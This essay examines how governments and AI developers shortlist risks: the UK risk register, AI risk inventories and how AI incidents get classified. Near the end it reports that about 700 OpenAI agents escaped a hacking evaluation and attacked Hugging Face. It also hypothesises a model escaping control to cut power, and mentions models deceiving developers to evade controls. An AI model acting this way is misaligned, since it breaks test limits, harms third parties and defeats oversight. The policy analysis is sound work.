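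The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, lets readers see the risks as one list, group them by domain or show only each domain's average. Using the averages to make a shortlist could mislead. The AI safety domain, for example, includes both dangerous capabilities and AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed. The panel gave AI welfare low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems. Those ratings would lower the domain's average, making the whole domain seem less dangerous because of a gap in the scale.

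### Do the UK's six spotlight risks follow the matrix?

The UK government's guide to the 2026 register has a real shortlist of six spotlight risks, which can be compared with the matrix.

| Spotlight risk | Closest entry on the matrix | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disease X" pandemic | Pandemic | 5 | 4 |
| Water supply interruptions | Water infrastructure failure | 5 | 4 |
| Terrorist incident | Attacks in publicly accessible locations | 4 | 5 |
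| Major flooding | Coastal, river and surface water flooding | 4 | 3 |
| Power outage | National power outage | 5 | Below 4 |
| Threats from states and home defence | No single entry | – | – |

The pandemic, water failure and terrorist attacks would be on almost any list based on the matrix. Seven entries, including severe cold and digital resilience failure, would rank ahead of flooding because they have the same impact score and a higher likelihood score, but none of them has its own spotlight.

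The six risks are fairly varied, but they do not follow a quota. Two are infrastructure failures, of water and power. None of the six is a space or digital failure, although these account for five of the seven entries that rank above flooding.

The government says it chose areas in which planning by public bodies, businesses and voluntary groups would significantly improve resilience. Choosing by the benefit of planning rather than the size of the risk could explain the selection. A spotlight on power cuts, for example, also covers some of the consequences of severe space weather and other risks that have no place of their own. But the government has not published an estimate of how much any of these preparations would help, so outsiders cannot check whether six other risks would have been better choices.

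### What the next pound would buy

Neither a single scale nor a quota measures what preparation would achieve. Suppose a government has £20 million for two of these invented programmes, each of which costs £10 million:

| Risk | Domain | Expected deaths | Lives the programme would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Health | 1,000 | 20 |
| Smaller outbreak | Health | 600 | 30 |
| Attack on hospital computers | Cyber | 300 | 45 |
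| Attack on a water company | Cyber | 200 | 60 |

A single scale based on expected deaths would select the two health risks and save 50 lives. A quota of one per domain would select the pandemic and the hospital attack and save 65. The best choice is the two cyber programmes, which would save 105, although they address the two smallest risks and both belong to one domain. The quota saves more than the single scale only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the programme for smaller outbreaks saved 80 lives instead of 30, the single scale would save 100 and the quota 65, while the best pair would save 140.

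Ranking by lives saved per pound solves this problem unless the programmes overlap. Suppose both cyber programmes would fund much the same emergency response team, so that together they save 70 lives instead of 105. With the original figures for the other programmes, the best pair is now the programmes for the water attack and the smaller outbreak, which together save 90. No fixed ranking of the four programmes can account for this, because the value of one depends on which others the government has already funded.

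Overlap between risks can also make a programme more useful. Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model could help with cyber attacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce several risks at once. Their panellists also described race pressures as contributing to the most severe risks. Slowing a race between developers might therefore reduce more risk than the score for competitive dynamics suggests, but a strict quota could remove that entry from the list.

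Spending in proportion to expected harm, the rule that Saeri and colleagues attribute to ISO 31000, is right only under particular conditions. Let H be a risk's expected harm and x the money spent on it. A fixed budget does the most good when an extra pound would bring the same benefit whichever risk it was spent on. If each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original harm, the benefit grows with H × log x and an extra pound's benefit is proportional to H ÷ x, so x should be proportional to H. If the benefit instead grows with H × √x, an extra pound's benefit is proportional to H ÷ √x, so x should be proportional to H², and a risk with twice the expected harm should get four times the money. If some risks are also easier to reduce than others, expected harm alone can't determine the shares under either formula.

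Scoring each risk separately also misses correlation between the risks themselves. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening this year and would each fill 10,000 hospital beds. The expected demand is 2,000 beds whether or not they are linked. But the chance of needing 20,000 beds is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together. A country with 12,000 spare beds would be ten times as likely to be overwhelmed in the second case, even though each disaster would have the same scores in both.

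In its advice on state threats, the UK government tells organisations to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time. Compilers could list such a combination as a separate entry on a register. Listing every pair of 95 risks would take 4,465 entries, so they would have to select the pairs that share a cause or need the same emergency services.

### One scale with a minimum for each domain

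The most practical hybrid reserves one place for each domain and leaves the rest open to all. Whether the reserved places displace higher-ranked risks depends on the length of the list. The AI survey has seven domains, so a seven-place list would have no open places, and misalignment would be left out in favour of a risk with a lower probability of catastrophe. A ten-place list would have three open places, which would go to misalignment, environmental harm and competitive dynamics. It would then include all six of the risks most likely to become catastrophic and still cover every domain.

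To keep reserved places from going to trivial risks, a domain's best candidate should have to reach a basic level of expected harm or pass an admission test. If it doesn't, the place should be open to risks from any domain. Compilers should also name the highest-ranked risk that each reserved place displaced, so that readers can judge whether covering another domain was worth leaving that risk out.

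Compilers would also have to justify the number of places they reserve for each domain. Allocating places in proportion to the number of risks would favour domains that compilers had split into many narrow risks. Giving every domain the same number would favour domains that cover very little. Under either rule, compilers can change which risks make the list by redrawing boundaries, without changing any scores.

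Reserving places by kind of harm, as the EPA did with its four rankings, would avoid some of these arguments. A government could list the two worst risks for each of deaths, economic damage, environmental damage, and harm to rights and democracy. If one risk appeared more than once, the spare place could go to the highest-ranked risk not yet on the list. A cyber attack could qualify for the deaths or economic damage it might cause, and nobody would need to decide whether it was a health risk or an infrastructure risk. The government would still have to choose the kinds of harm and estimate each one well enough to rank risks by it.

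How much protection a domain needs also depends on what the list is for. If officials use it to decide which risks to monitor, an extra entry might take an analyst a few days, so it makes sense to reserve a generous minimum number of places for each domain in case the scores are wrong. If each place comes with £50 million, a mistaken place could lead to deaths that the money would have prevented elsewhere. The government should then compare the programmes it could fund, and a reserved place should guarantee only that the domain's best programme is considered.

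## What do shortlists leave out?

Reserving a place for each domain helps only risks that are already candidates, and most possible harms never become candidates. Officials reject some harms for the register and merge others into a scenario meant to represent them all. A harm on the list can also score too low because it exceeds the top of the scale or because no criterion covers it.

### The UK's admission tests

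The UK government described how it chose entries in a methodology for the National Security Risk Assessment, which it later disclosed to the public inquiry into Covid-19. Departments keep long risk registers of their own, and officials used four broad tests to filter them:

| Test | What a risk had to show |
|---|---|
| Type | It would be a civil emergency as defined in law, or another serious threat to national security |
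| Likelihood | It had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or, for an attack, there was credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability |
| Impact | It would do considerable harm and be a major challenge to respond to |
| Representativeness | Its consequences were not very similar to those of another entry |

Officials could also reject a risk because there was too little evidence to assess it. They kept the rejected risks on a list for later review.

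The document misprints the minimum likelihood, giving 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) instead of 0.001%. An official who relied on the percentage would have included risks up to a hundred times rarer than the intended minimum.

A more serious problem is that the floor applies regardless of impact. A catastrophe with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the UK, about 69 million people, falls below the floor, although its expected toll is 345 deaths a year. An accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people could pass with an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. Officials who applied the floor strictly would reject the catastrophe even though its expected toll is 34,500 times that of the accident.

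Nobody can estimate such small chances well, and a register with no minimum likelihood would fill up with far-fetched disasters. But the tests put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risk. A danger from a new technology may have no track record and no known attacker, so it could fail the likelihood test only because nobody has studied it. The register would then omit it, just as it would omit a danger that researchers had studied and found negligible.

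The impact test also fits poorly with the scoring. According to the methodology, a risk that scores 0 on several dimensions is unlikely to do enough harm to qualify. But the government now says the most severe consequences mainly determine a risk's overall score. A hazard that would ruin the environment and do little other harm might therefore be left off the register, even though its score would place it near the top.

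The case for leaving out near-duplicates is stronger, because risks with the same consequences need much the same response. However, their causes may need completely different prevention. For example, a storm and a cyber attack can both cut the power, but they are prevented in different ways. Officials who merge such risks can still prepare for the consequences, but they may overlook a cause they could have stopped.

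### One scenario for every pandemic

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the UK government ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. It had therefore put roughly the right hazard first, but the content of its entry for that hazard was flawed.

Before the pandemic, assessors had only two scenarios for infectious diseases in people. These are the 2019 versions:

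| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumed response | No countermeasures | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario and a thousand times the toll in the smaller one. The health department had based the smaller scenario on SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2002–2003. Its scientific advisers had called an event of this kind likely, but cautioned that they could not yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely.

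The assumptions about the response mattered at least as much as the death tolls. Planners who expected influenza assumed that nobody would trace contacts, and those who expected another SARS assumed that a little tracing would be enough, so neither scenario gave the government a reason to build a national tracing system.

An entry on the register did not guarantee a plan either. Between 2008 and 2019, UK assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received only individual health agencies' interim plans, and was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

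Relying on one scenario was the first of five flaws the Inquiry found. It also criticised the government for planning to cope with a disease instead of stopping its spread, and for overlooking how one emergency sets off others. It found that assessors had paid too little attention to long-term weaknesses, such as poor health and poverty, and had not connected their assessment to what the country could do.

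The assessment also left out the harm caused by responding to an event, because it scored only single events. In April 2022, a government board noted that GDP had fallen by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and that nobody had fully assessed the risks of such measures. Assessors described links between risks in words but gave no score to several emergencies happening together.

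Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. The system was meant to identify the capabilities the country would need and adapt them quickly. She said her team did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) similarly defends the influenza-like scenario that the public register used before 2023. Officials expected a plan for influenza to overlap considerably with plans for other diseases spread by the respiratory route, and the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share.

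This is a good argument for hospital beds and mortuaries, which a country needs in any severe pandemic. It is weaker for measures that depend on how a disease spreads. Contact tracing works best when there is time to reach people before they infect others, so someone planning only for influenza, which spreads from one person to the next within a few days, would see less use for tracing. Planning for common consequences also assumes that people are already ill.

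The Inquiry found that SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even at pandemic scale. It rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen, and called the missing scenario a "fundamental error". Hindsight makes that verdict easier, but assessors already had a coronavirus on their list and only needed to ask what would happen if contact tracing failed.

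The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* page recommends moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given the government similar advice in 2021, after the first external review of its risk assessment. The 2022 assessment included more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, and the government says it has since been adding a variety of scenarios.

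The public matrix shows little of this so far. In the 2025 edition, four animal diseases, including African horse sickness, each have their own point, while human pandemics share one. Planners may use other versions that the government does not publish. The Inquiry was also concerned that officials might choose the extra scenarios mainly by likelihood, which could leave out the rare, severe ones again.

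### Beyond the top of the scale

A disaster on the register can still be hard to tell apart from much smaller ones. In the 2025 edition's example scale, the top band for deaths begins at just over 1,000 and has no upper limit. Each lower band spans roughly a fivefold range. The table shows how the scale would look if it continued upwards in the same way.

| Event | Deaths in the UK | Score on the current scale | Score on a longer scale |
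|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging disease scenario of 2019 | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| Disaster that just reaches the top band | 1,001 | 5 | 5 |
| Influenza scenario of 2019 | 820,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Death of the whole population | About 69 million | 5 | 11 |

The current scale puts 8 deaths and 9 deaths at different levels, but 1,001 and 69 million at the same level. A longer scale would help, but the most extreme version of a hazard would probably never be scored on it. Assessors set aside highly unlikely versions when they write the scenario, and the minimum likelihood for inclusion could exclude any they kept.

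The cap matters because a threat to human survival requires different preparation from a disaster that kills 5,000 people, even though both would need a national response. Most emergency plans assume that a government is still working, that supplies can come from elsewhere and that the country will recover. A threat that made all three assumptions false would need measures such as ways to grow food without sunlight, which nobody would choose on the basis of a score of 5 alone.

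The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, since assessors can't estimate it with confidence for every risk. It preferred to consider impact and how well prepared the country is. The Inquiry agreed. This would help with rare catastrophes, but planners would still need some idea of likelihood to choose among the many severe risks they are unprepared for.

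The Inquiry also wanted the government to put "whole-system" emergencies, such as pandemics, in a separate category and have the Cabinet Office, rather than a single department, lead preparations for them. This would separate a pandemic from an explosion that killed 1,001 people, but would still group it with human extinction, because both would affect the whole system.

A House of Lords committee had already considered such dangers in its 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, and wanted the government to publish more of its classified assessment. This would help outsiders notice what is missing but would not extend the scale.

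The United States has tried a separate list. A 2022 law required the federal government to assess risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or end in human extinction, and RAND published a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. With a separate list, officials don't have to rank a supervolcano against a winter storm they expect within five years, but they also can't use the list to work out how much money to move from storms to supervolcanoes.

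### Harm outside the country

The UK's focus on domestic harm leaves out most of the people who would die in a disaster abroad. In the earlier methodology, the human welfare indicators covered all deaths in the UK but only those of British nationals abroad. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 230,000 people, of whom about 150 were British. On the current scale for deaths, 150 deaths would score a 3.

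Other people's deaths could still affect the score indirectly, for example if they damaged international relations or caused migration.

The domestic focus is sensible because the government uses the register to prepare the UK for emergencies and can decide on foreign aid separately. But if every country does the same, no national register shows the total harm from a global disaster. A disaster that killed 900 people in each of 190 countries would kill 171,000 in total, but no country using the UK's scale would put its own deaths in the top band.

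### How 1,725 AI risks became 24

The inventory behind the Delphi survey of AI risks also involved many decisions about what to leave out. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) searched for documents that classify AI risks, found 17,288 records and screened 7,945 of them. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 from experts' suggestions, for a total of 74.

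The researchers copied each document's risks into a database, keeping the original wording where possible. They tried to sort the risks into an existing classification and changed its categories wherever a risk did not fit. They repeated this until 1,506 of the 1,725 entries fit into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The remaining 219 were too vague or did not describe a risk. One framework, for example, listed regulation without explaining what could go wrong.

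Cutting 1,725 entries to 24 is less drastic than it sounds, because many of the entries must describe much the same danger. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025), an earlier edition, found that 59% of the documents mentioned the compromise of privacy. The database had about 770 entries in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). It more than doubled in 16 months as the team added frameworks, so its growth reflects how much people had written about AI risks, not how dangerous AI had become.

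Some risks were lost before the sorting began, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one industry or one type of risk. They needed limits to finish the work, and they suggest that people interested in a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, might do better with a specialised list. But a danger that only medical specialists had written about could be missing from the 24.

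How often a risk appears in the inventory is a poor guide to its importance. In the 2025 edition, AI that fails or performs unreliably accounted for 9% of the entries and exposure to toxic content for 8%. Competitive dynamics accounted for only 1%, but the Delphi panel later gave it the joint highest mean severity. A shortlist of the most frequently mentioned risks would have left it out.

Most published lists are much narrower than the inventory. On average, the frameworks in it cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and only 3% include the welfare of AI systems.

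### What the developers' lists cover

AI developers' lists are even narrower. The table shows which of the 24 subdomains each list covers. A subdomain counts as covered if the list addresses any substantial part of it.

| List | Subdomains covered | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tracked domains | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | 2 |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; misalignment | 3 |
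| Google DeepMind's thresholds | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; misalignment; disinformation and influence | 4 |
| The EU code's required risks | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; misalignment; disinformation and influence | 4 |

Including OpenAI's research categories would raise its count to three. Twenty subdomains are missing from every list, or 19 if Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold also covers fraud and targeted manipulation. The four covered subdomains come from two of the seven domains, malicious use and AI system safety.

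The count overstates Anthropic's coverage of weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic gets credit for this subdomain because it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but the subdomain also includes malware and autonomous weapons. The count also understates what developers do about the missing risks, many of which they deal with elsewhere, for example in their usage policies.

Low severity does not explain most of the gaps. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and at least 14 of those 18 appear on none of the four lists. The missing risks include three of the five that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The panel's probabilities may be far too high, but a developer would need a reason to trust them less for concentrated power than for weapons.

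A better explanation is that these lists consist of capability thresholds, which apply to what a model can do. Developers can test whether a model writes malware, but testing it won't show whether its data centres use too much energy, whether companies are racing one another or whether regulators have fallen behind. Environmental harm, competitive dynamics and governance failure are therefore hard to put on such a list, whatever selection tests a developer applies.

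Developers can reasonably say that no single company could fix governance. They are more responsible for competitive dynamics and power centralisation, which come partly from their own decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss competitors in their frameworks, but mainly as a reason to adjust their own commitments. A company also has little incentive to list its own market power as a hazard, so regulators are better placed to keep a list of these risks.

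### Harms without a criterion

Unlike most neglected subjects, the welfare of AI systems was one of the 24 risks in the Delphi survey. But experts had no proper way to score it, because the severity scale's ten areas of harm all centred on people, institutions, property or the environment. Saeri and colleagues told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected the awkward question more than the importance of the risk.

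The other questions had the same problem. When the survey asked who was vulnerable to each risk, the possible answers were groups such as developers, users and the public, with no option for AI systems. When it asked who was responsible for addressing the risk, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people.

The researchers adapted their scale from two existing frameworks for the harm that AI does, which seems to be why it has no row for harm to AI systems. Adding one would have meant deciding what counts as harming an AI system, when nobody knows whether any can be harmed. The researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as evidence that the risk is unimportant. Leaving the score blank is more honest than giving a low number, which readers could mistake for a finding.

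Animals are also left out at an earlier stage. The severity scale has no row for them and none of the 24 subdomains is about them, so the experts had no animal risk to rate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted harm to animals. An AI system that made factory farming cheaper and crueller could be rated negligible in every area, or even beneficial because it lowered food prices.

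The UK register has a similar gap even though it lists several animal diseases. A major outbreak of foot and mouth disease had an impact score of 4 in 2025, which reflects harms such as lost income and disruption. None of the seven dimensions behind the score measures animal suffering, although authorities slaughtered more than six million animals during the 2001 outbreak.

### When is an omission justified?

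Every shortlist has to omit things, and Hammond's concern about capacity is serious. UK assessors already have to score 95 risks on seven dimensions of impact, which takes 665 scores. Three scenarios for every risk would raise that to 1,995 and leave departments less time to check each score. Departments could instead write extra scenarios only for the risks where a mistake would do the most harm. The 2026 matrix has six entries in the top impact band, and two more scenarios for each would add 84 scores, or about 13%.

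An omission is reasoned if someone considered the risk, gave a relevant reason for leaving it out and can reverse the decision when the reason no longer holds. The UK's focus on domestic harm meets this standard, provided nobody uses the register to set global priorities. OpenAI's decision not to track nuclear weapons also meets it, because OpenAI explained the decision and put the risk on a list for further research. Dropping near-duplicates is also reasonable when their causes require the same preventive measures.

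The omission of a coronavirus pandemic does not meet this standard. Officials had reasons for generally using representative scenarios, but the Inquiry found that they had not properly considered a new disease that spread like influenza and needed large-scale contact tracing. The AI survey also appears to have left out animals by accident, because it borrowed a scale and list of categories that omitted them. The likelihood floor is a reasoned way to exclude an accident that experts have studied and found extremely rare, but not a risk whose probability nobody has tried to estimate.

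The UK's list of risks under review is a good basis for catching such mistakes. If the government published the less sensitive entries with the reason for each rejection, outside experts could challenge a probability or supply missing evidence. AI developers could do the same with the 24 subdomains, which Slattery and colleagues already recommend as a checklist for design reviews. For each subdomain, a company would state whether it has a threshold, handles the risk in some other way or does nothing about it. This would take a few pages and would not require any new thresholds.

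## To which domain does an AI risk belong?

Per-domain quotas and departmental ownership both work best if every risk has one main domain. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to disable a hospital's computers and patients die. Compilers could reasonably file this risk under cyber, health, crime or AI. Their choice affects which department prepares for it and which other risks it competes with for a place on a shortlist. The same danger can therefore be shortlisted under one domain but left out under another.

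### Tool, cause, target and condition

AI risks are hard to assign to a domain partly because domains are named for different things. "Biological" refers to what does the harm, "cyber" to the route it takes, and "societal" to who suffers it. AI can be involved at any of these points, and it can have at least four roles in a disaster.

| Part played by AI | Example | Domain that might otherwise own the risk |
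|---|---|---|
| Tool | Someone uses a model to design a biological weapon | Biosecurity |
| Cause | A biased model makes unfair decisions about people | Societal |
| Target | An attacker inserts harmful data into a model's training data | Cyber |
| Condition that worsens another hazard | AI-made disinformation reduces trust in government, so fewer people follow its advice in an epidemic | Health |

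One event can involve several of these. A fraudster might use one model to corrupt the data behind another that a bank relies on to detect fraud.

Two categories in the Delphi survey of AI risks are especially hard to separate. Saeri and colleagues define "weapons and cyberattacks" as harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and "dangerous capabilities" as harm from a model's abilities that could arise through misuse, misalignment or accident. They accept that the two overlap in practice. A model that helps someone synthesise a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

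This rule works better for past events than for future ones. After an attack, investigators may be able to find out whether a person was directing the model. Beforehand, the same ability to design a pathogen could lead to harm by several routes. An expert who thinks of a biological attack when rating both categories will count it in both probabilities.

The MIT repository lists each risk under its single most relevant category, though it does not treat the categories as mutually exclusive. This prevents double counting in a database, but not in a survey, where experts see only the category descriptions and decide for themselves what each one includes.

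### Acute, chronic or both?

The UK government covers much of the risk from AI in a separate list of chronic risks. The matrix includes only acute risks, which are sudden emergencies. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, groups 26 risks into seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitical, environmental, societal, biosecurity, and economic. AI is in the technology theme, while the risks from fraud, disinformation and engineering biology, all of which AI could make worse, are in three others.

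The government considered estimates of probability and impact less effective for systemic, long-lasting pressures, so officials assessed the chronic risks differently. They gathered evidence on the current situation, which experts inside and outside government then challenged. Next, they used scenarios and workshops to explore how each risk might develop, and then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They have not published an assessment of end-to-end encryption, one of the 26 chronic risks, because it is still under review.

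This process does not rank the chronic risks by likelihood or severity. The closest thing to a ranking is a count of the links between risks. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities. State threats have the most links in total, including 11 to acute risks. The government does not name AI among the most connected risks, although the AI entry gives seven example links, including links to organised crime and to chemical and biological attacks.

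The government counts links to help officials find policies that would reduce several risks at once. The count would be a poor way to set priorities, because a weak link adds as much to it as a strong one. It also depends on how compilers divide the entries. A chronic risk that makes flooding worse would have three links if the register listed coastal, river and surface water flooding separately, but only one if it combined them.

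The distinction between acute and chronic risks depends on how harm unfolds, and AI can cause harm both quickly and slowly. Its gradual effects, such as lost jobs and declining trust, fit sensibly on the chronic list. But if a model escaped its developer's control and shut down a power network in an afternoon, that would be an acute emergency by the government's definition. A subject can be on both lists. The government treats changes in the nature of terrorism as a chronic risk and particular kinds of terrorist attack as acute risks.

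In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. The government's guide to the July 2026 register describes no new entry about loss of control. So officials are tracking the risk, but readers of the public matrix can't compare it with a pandemic or a power cut.

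Several parts of government have a stake in the risk of losing control of AI. The House of Lords Library notes that in October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, included AI systems that may evade human control among potential future threats. DSIT handles questions about coordination across government, and its minister Kanishka Narayan answered one in March 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, written answer). The Cabinet Office gives each risk in the national assessment a single lead department, so an acute entry for loss of control would also show which department would lead the response.

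AI is still considered in the assessment of acute risks, because the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks affect it. The UK government gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster, and easier for less skilled attackers to launch.

### How boundaries change a ranking

Suppose a shortlist includes every risk with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues use this level to compare risks, though they describe it as a reference point and not an objective threshold. One broad AI risk has a 20% chance. Compilers then split it into four narrower risks that are equally likely and independent. The probability of each part, p, is given by:

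1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.20, so p = 1 − 0.80^(1/4) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

The whole risk passes the 10% bar but none of its parts does, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is still 20%. Splitting the risk in two instead gives each half a probability of about 10.6%, so both pass. The same danger can therefore take up one place, two places or none, depending on how it is divided.

These figures hold only if the four parts are independent. If at most one of the four could happen, each would have a 5% chance. If all four always happened together, each would have a 20% chance, and the shortlist would include the same danger four times.

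The effect of splitting also depends on how compilers select risks:

| Selection rule | One entry at 20% | Four entries at 5.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risks of at least 10% | Kept | All dropped |
| Score by UK likelihood band | One entry scores 4 | Four entries score 4 |
| One place for the domain, whose next most likely risk is at 8% | Gets the place | Lose it to the other risk |
| Places in proportion to the number of entries | Counts once | Count four times |

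If each domain gets one place on a list, a domain keeps its place when compilers split one of its entries into several, but the place may go to a smaller danger. If domains get places in proportion to their number of entries, the split gives that domain more places. Suppose a list has 12 places for four domains with six entries each, so every domain gets three. If compilers split one entry into four, its domain has nine of the 27 entries and gets four places, leaving eight for the other three domains to share.

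The way the UK register divides flooding into separate entries may already affect how it ranks. The three flooding entries each have a 1–5% chance over five years, which gives them a likelihood score of 3. The chance of at least one happening could be anywhere from 1%, if all three are at the bottom of the band and always happen together, to 15%, if all three are at the top and never coincide. Any figure above 5% would score 4, which would put flooding in the same cell as severe cold and space weather. The government has good reasons to plan for the three kinds separately, but it could also publish their combined likelihood.

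Splitting a risk can matter even when the harm is certain. If AI-enabled fraud cost $120 billion over five years, it would exceed the Delphi survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but if it were split into four types of fraud that cost $30 billion each, none of them would.

Merging two risks requires an estimate of their overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 21.5% if every weapons or cyberattack catastrophe also counted as a dangerous capabilities catastrophe, about 38% if the two were independent, and 42.5% if they never happened together.

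The definitions suggest substantial overlap, because many serious attacks with AI would rely on a dangerous capability. But a state could cause mass deaths with autonomous weapons that have none of the listed abilities, such as deception or self-replication. The survey doesn't give joint probabilities, so it can't narrow the range much.

Merging the two would also free a place in a top five ranked by probability of catastrophe, and competitive dynamics would move up from sixth to fifth.

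If each domain gets one place on the list, the result depends on where compilers put the merged risk. MIT's classification puts weapons and cyberattacks under malicious actors and misuse, and dangerous capabilities under AI system safety. If the merged risk went under malicious actors, misalignment, with about a 17% chance of catastrophe, would take the place for AI system safety. If it went under AI system safety, misalignment would stay off the list, and the place for malicious actors would go to disinformation or fraud, each with a chance of no more than 14%.

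### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that even an event that has already happened can be hard to classify. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI models had escaped the company's control during testing and attacked the AI platform. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part over six days. They were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation.

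The incident was a cyber failure for Hugging Face, because intruders broke into its systems, and a loss of control for OpenAI, because its agents acted outside the limits of the test. It was also an evaluation failure, because a test of hacking ability led to hacking outside the test environment.

All three descriptions can be true, because they refer to different stages of the same event. But each suggests a different remedy: stronger network defences, models that stay within their instructions, or better isolation during tests. The second and third are probably more useful for prevention, since better defences at Hugging Face would have protected only one possible target. The cyber label is more useful for the emergency response, because the victim has to remove the intruders and repair its systems regardless of who or what sent them.

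The Delphi rule would exclude weapons and cyberattacks, because no person was using the agents as a weapon. Dangerous capabilities and misalignment would both remain possible categories. Under the UK's method, it is unclear whether an attack that no person ordered counts as malicious. If it counts as an accident, the longer assessment period could give it a higher likelihood score.

Legal definitions add other boundaries, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these definitions. California's law on frontier AI treats loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Hugging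 Face attack began during an evaluation of hacking, so lawyers could disagree about whether the exception for evaluations applies.

Under the EU's AI Act, an event is instead a "serious incident" only if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An event that most people would call a loss of control could therefore fall outside both laws if it injured nobody and did little damage.

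Sidhu and colleagues also ask when repeated failures should count as one incident. An attack by 700 agents on one company could count as one incident or 700. The choice would greatly change any estimate from incident records of how often developers lose control of AI.

### Do people classify AI incidents in the same way?

Compilers could apply even an imperfect set of categories consistently if people usually chose the same category for an incident. Studies of whether people agree have had mixed results, and most used small samples.

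The highest agreement comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), whose author asked an engineer at Meta to sort 20 AI incidents into six classes. The engineer saw the definitions but not the author's answers, and agreed with the author on all 20. Researchers often report such results as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

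The two agreed on all 20 incidents, which gives a kappa of 1. They would have agreed on about 21% by chance, and agreement on 16 incidents would have given a kappa of about 0.75. With only 20 incidents, perfect agreement is still consistent with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The engineer also identified four ambiguous cases. In two of them, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the cause was a model error and the consequence was legal liability.

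*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used a larger sample, 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Agreement between coders was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The coders later discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which don't show how often they had first disagreed.

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people who had helped design a classification of AI security incidents applied it to five cases. Their scores on an agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Five cases is a very small sample, and people who had not worked on the categories might agree less.

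Automation can make labels more consistent without making them more accurate. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random errors, but not errors the model makes consistently. It also doesn't settle borderline cases, since a category the model chooses half the time still has a 50% chance of being kept.

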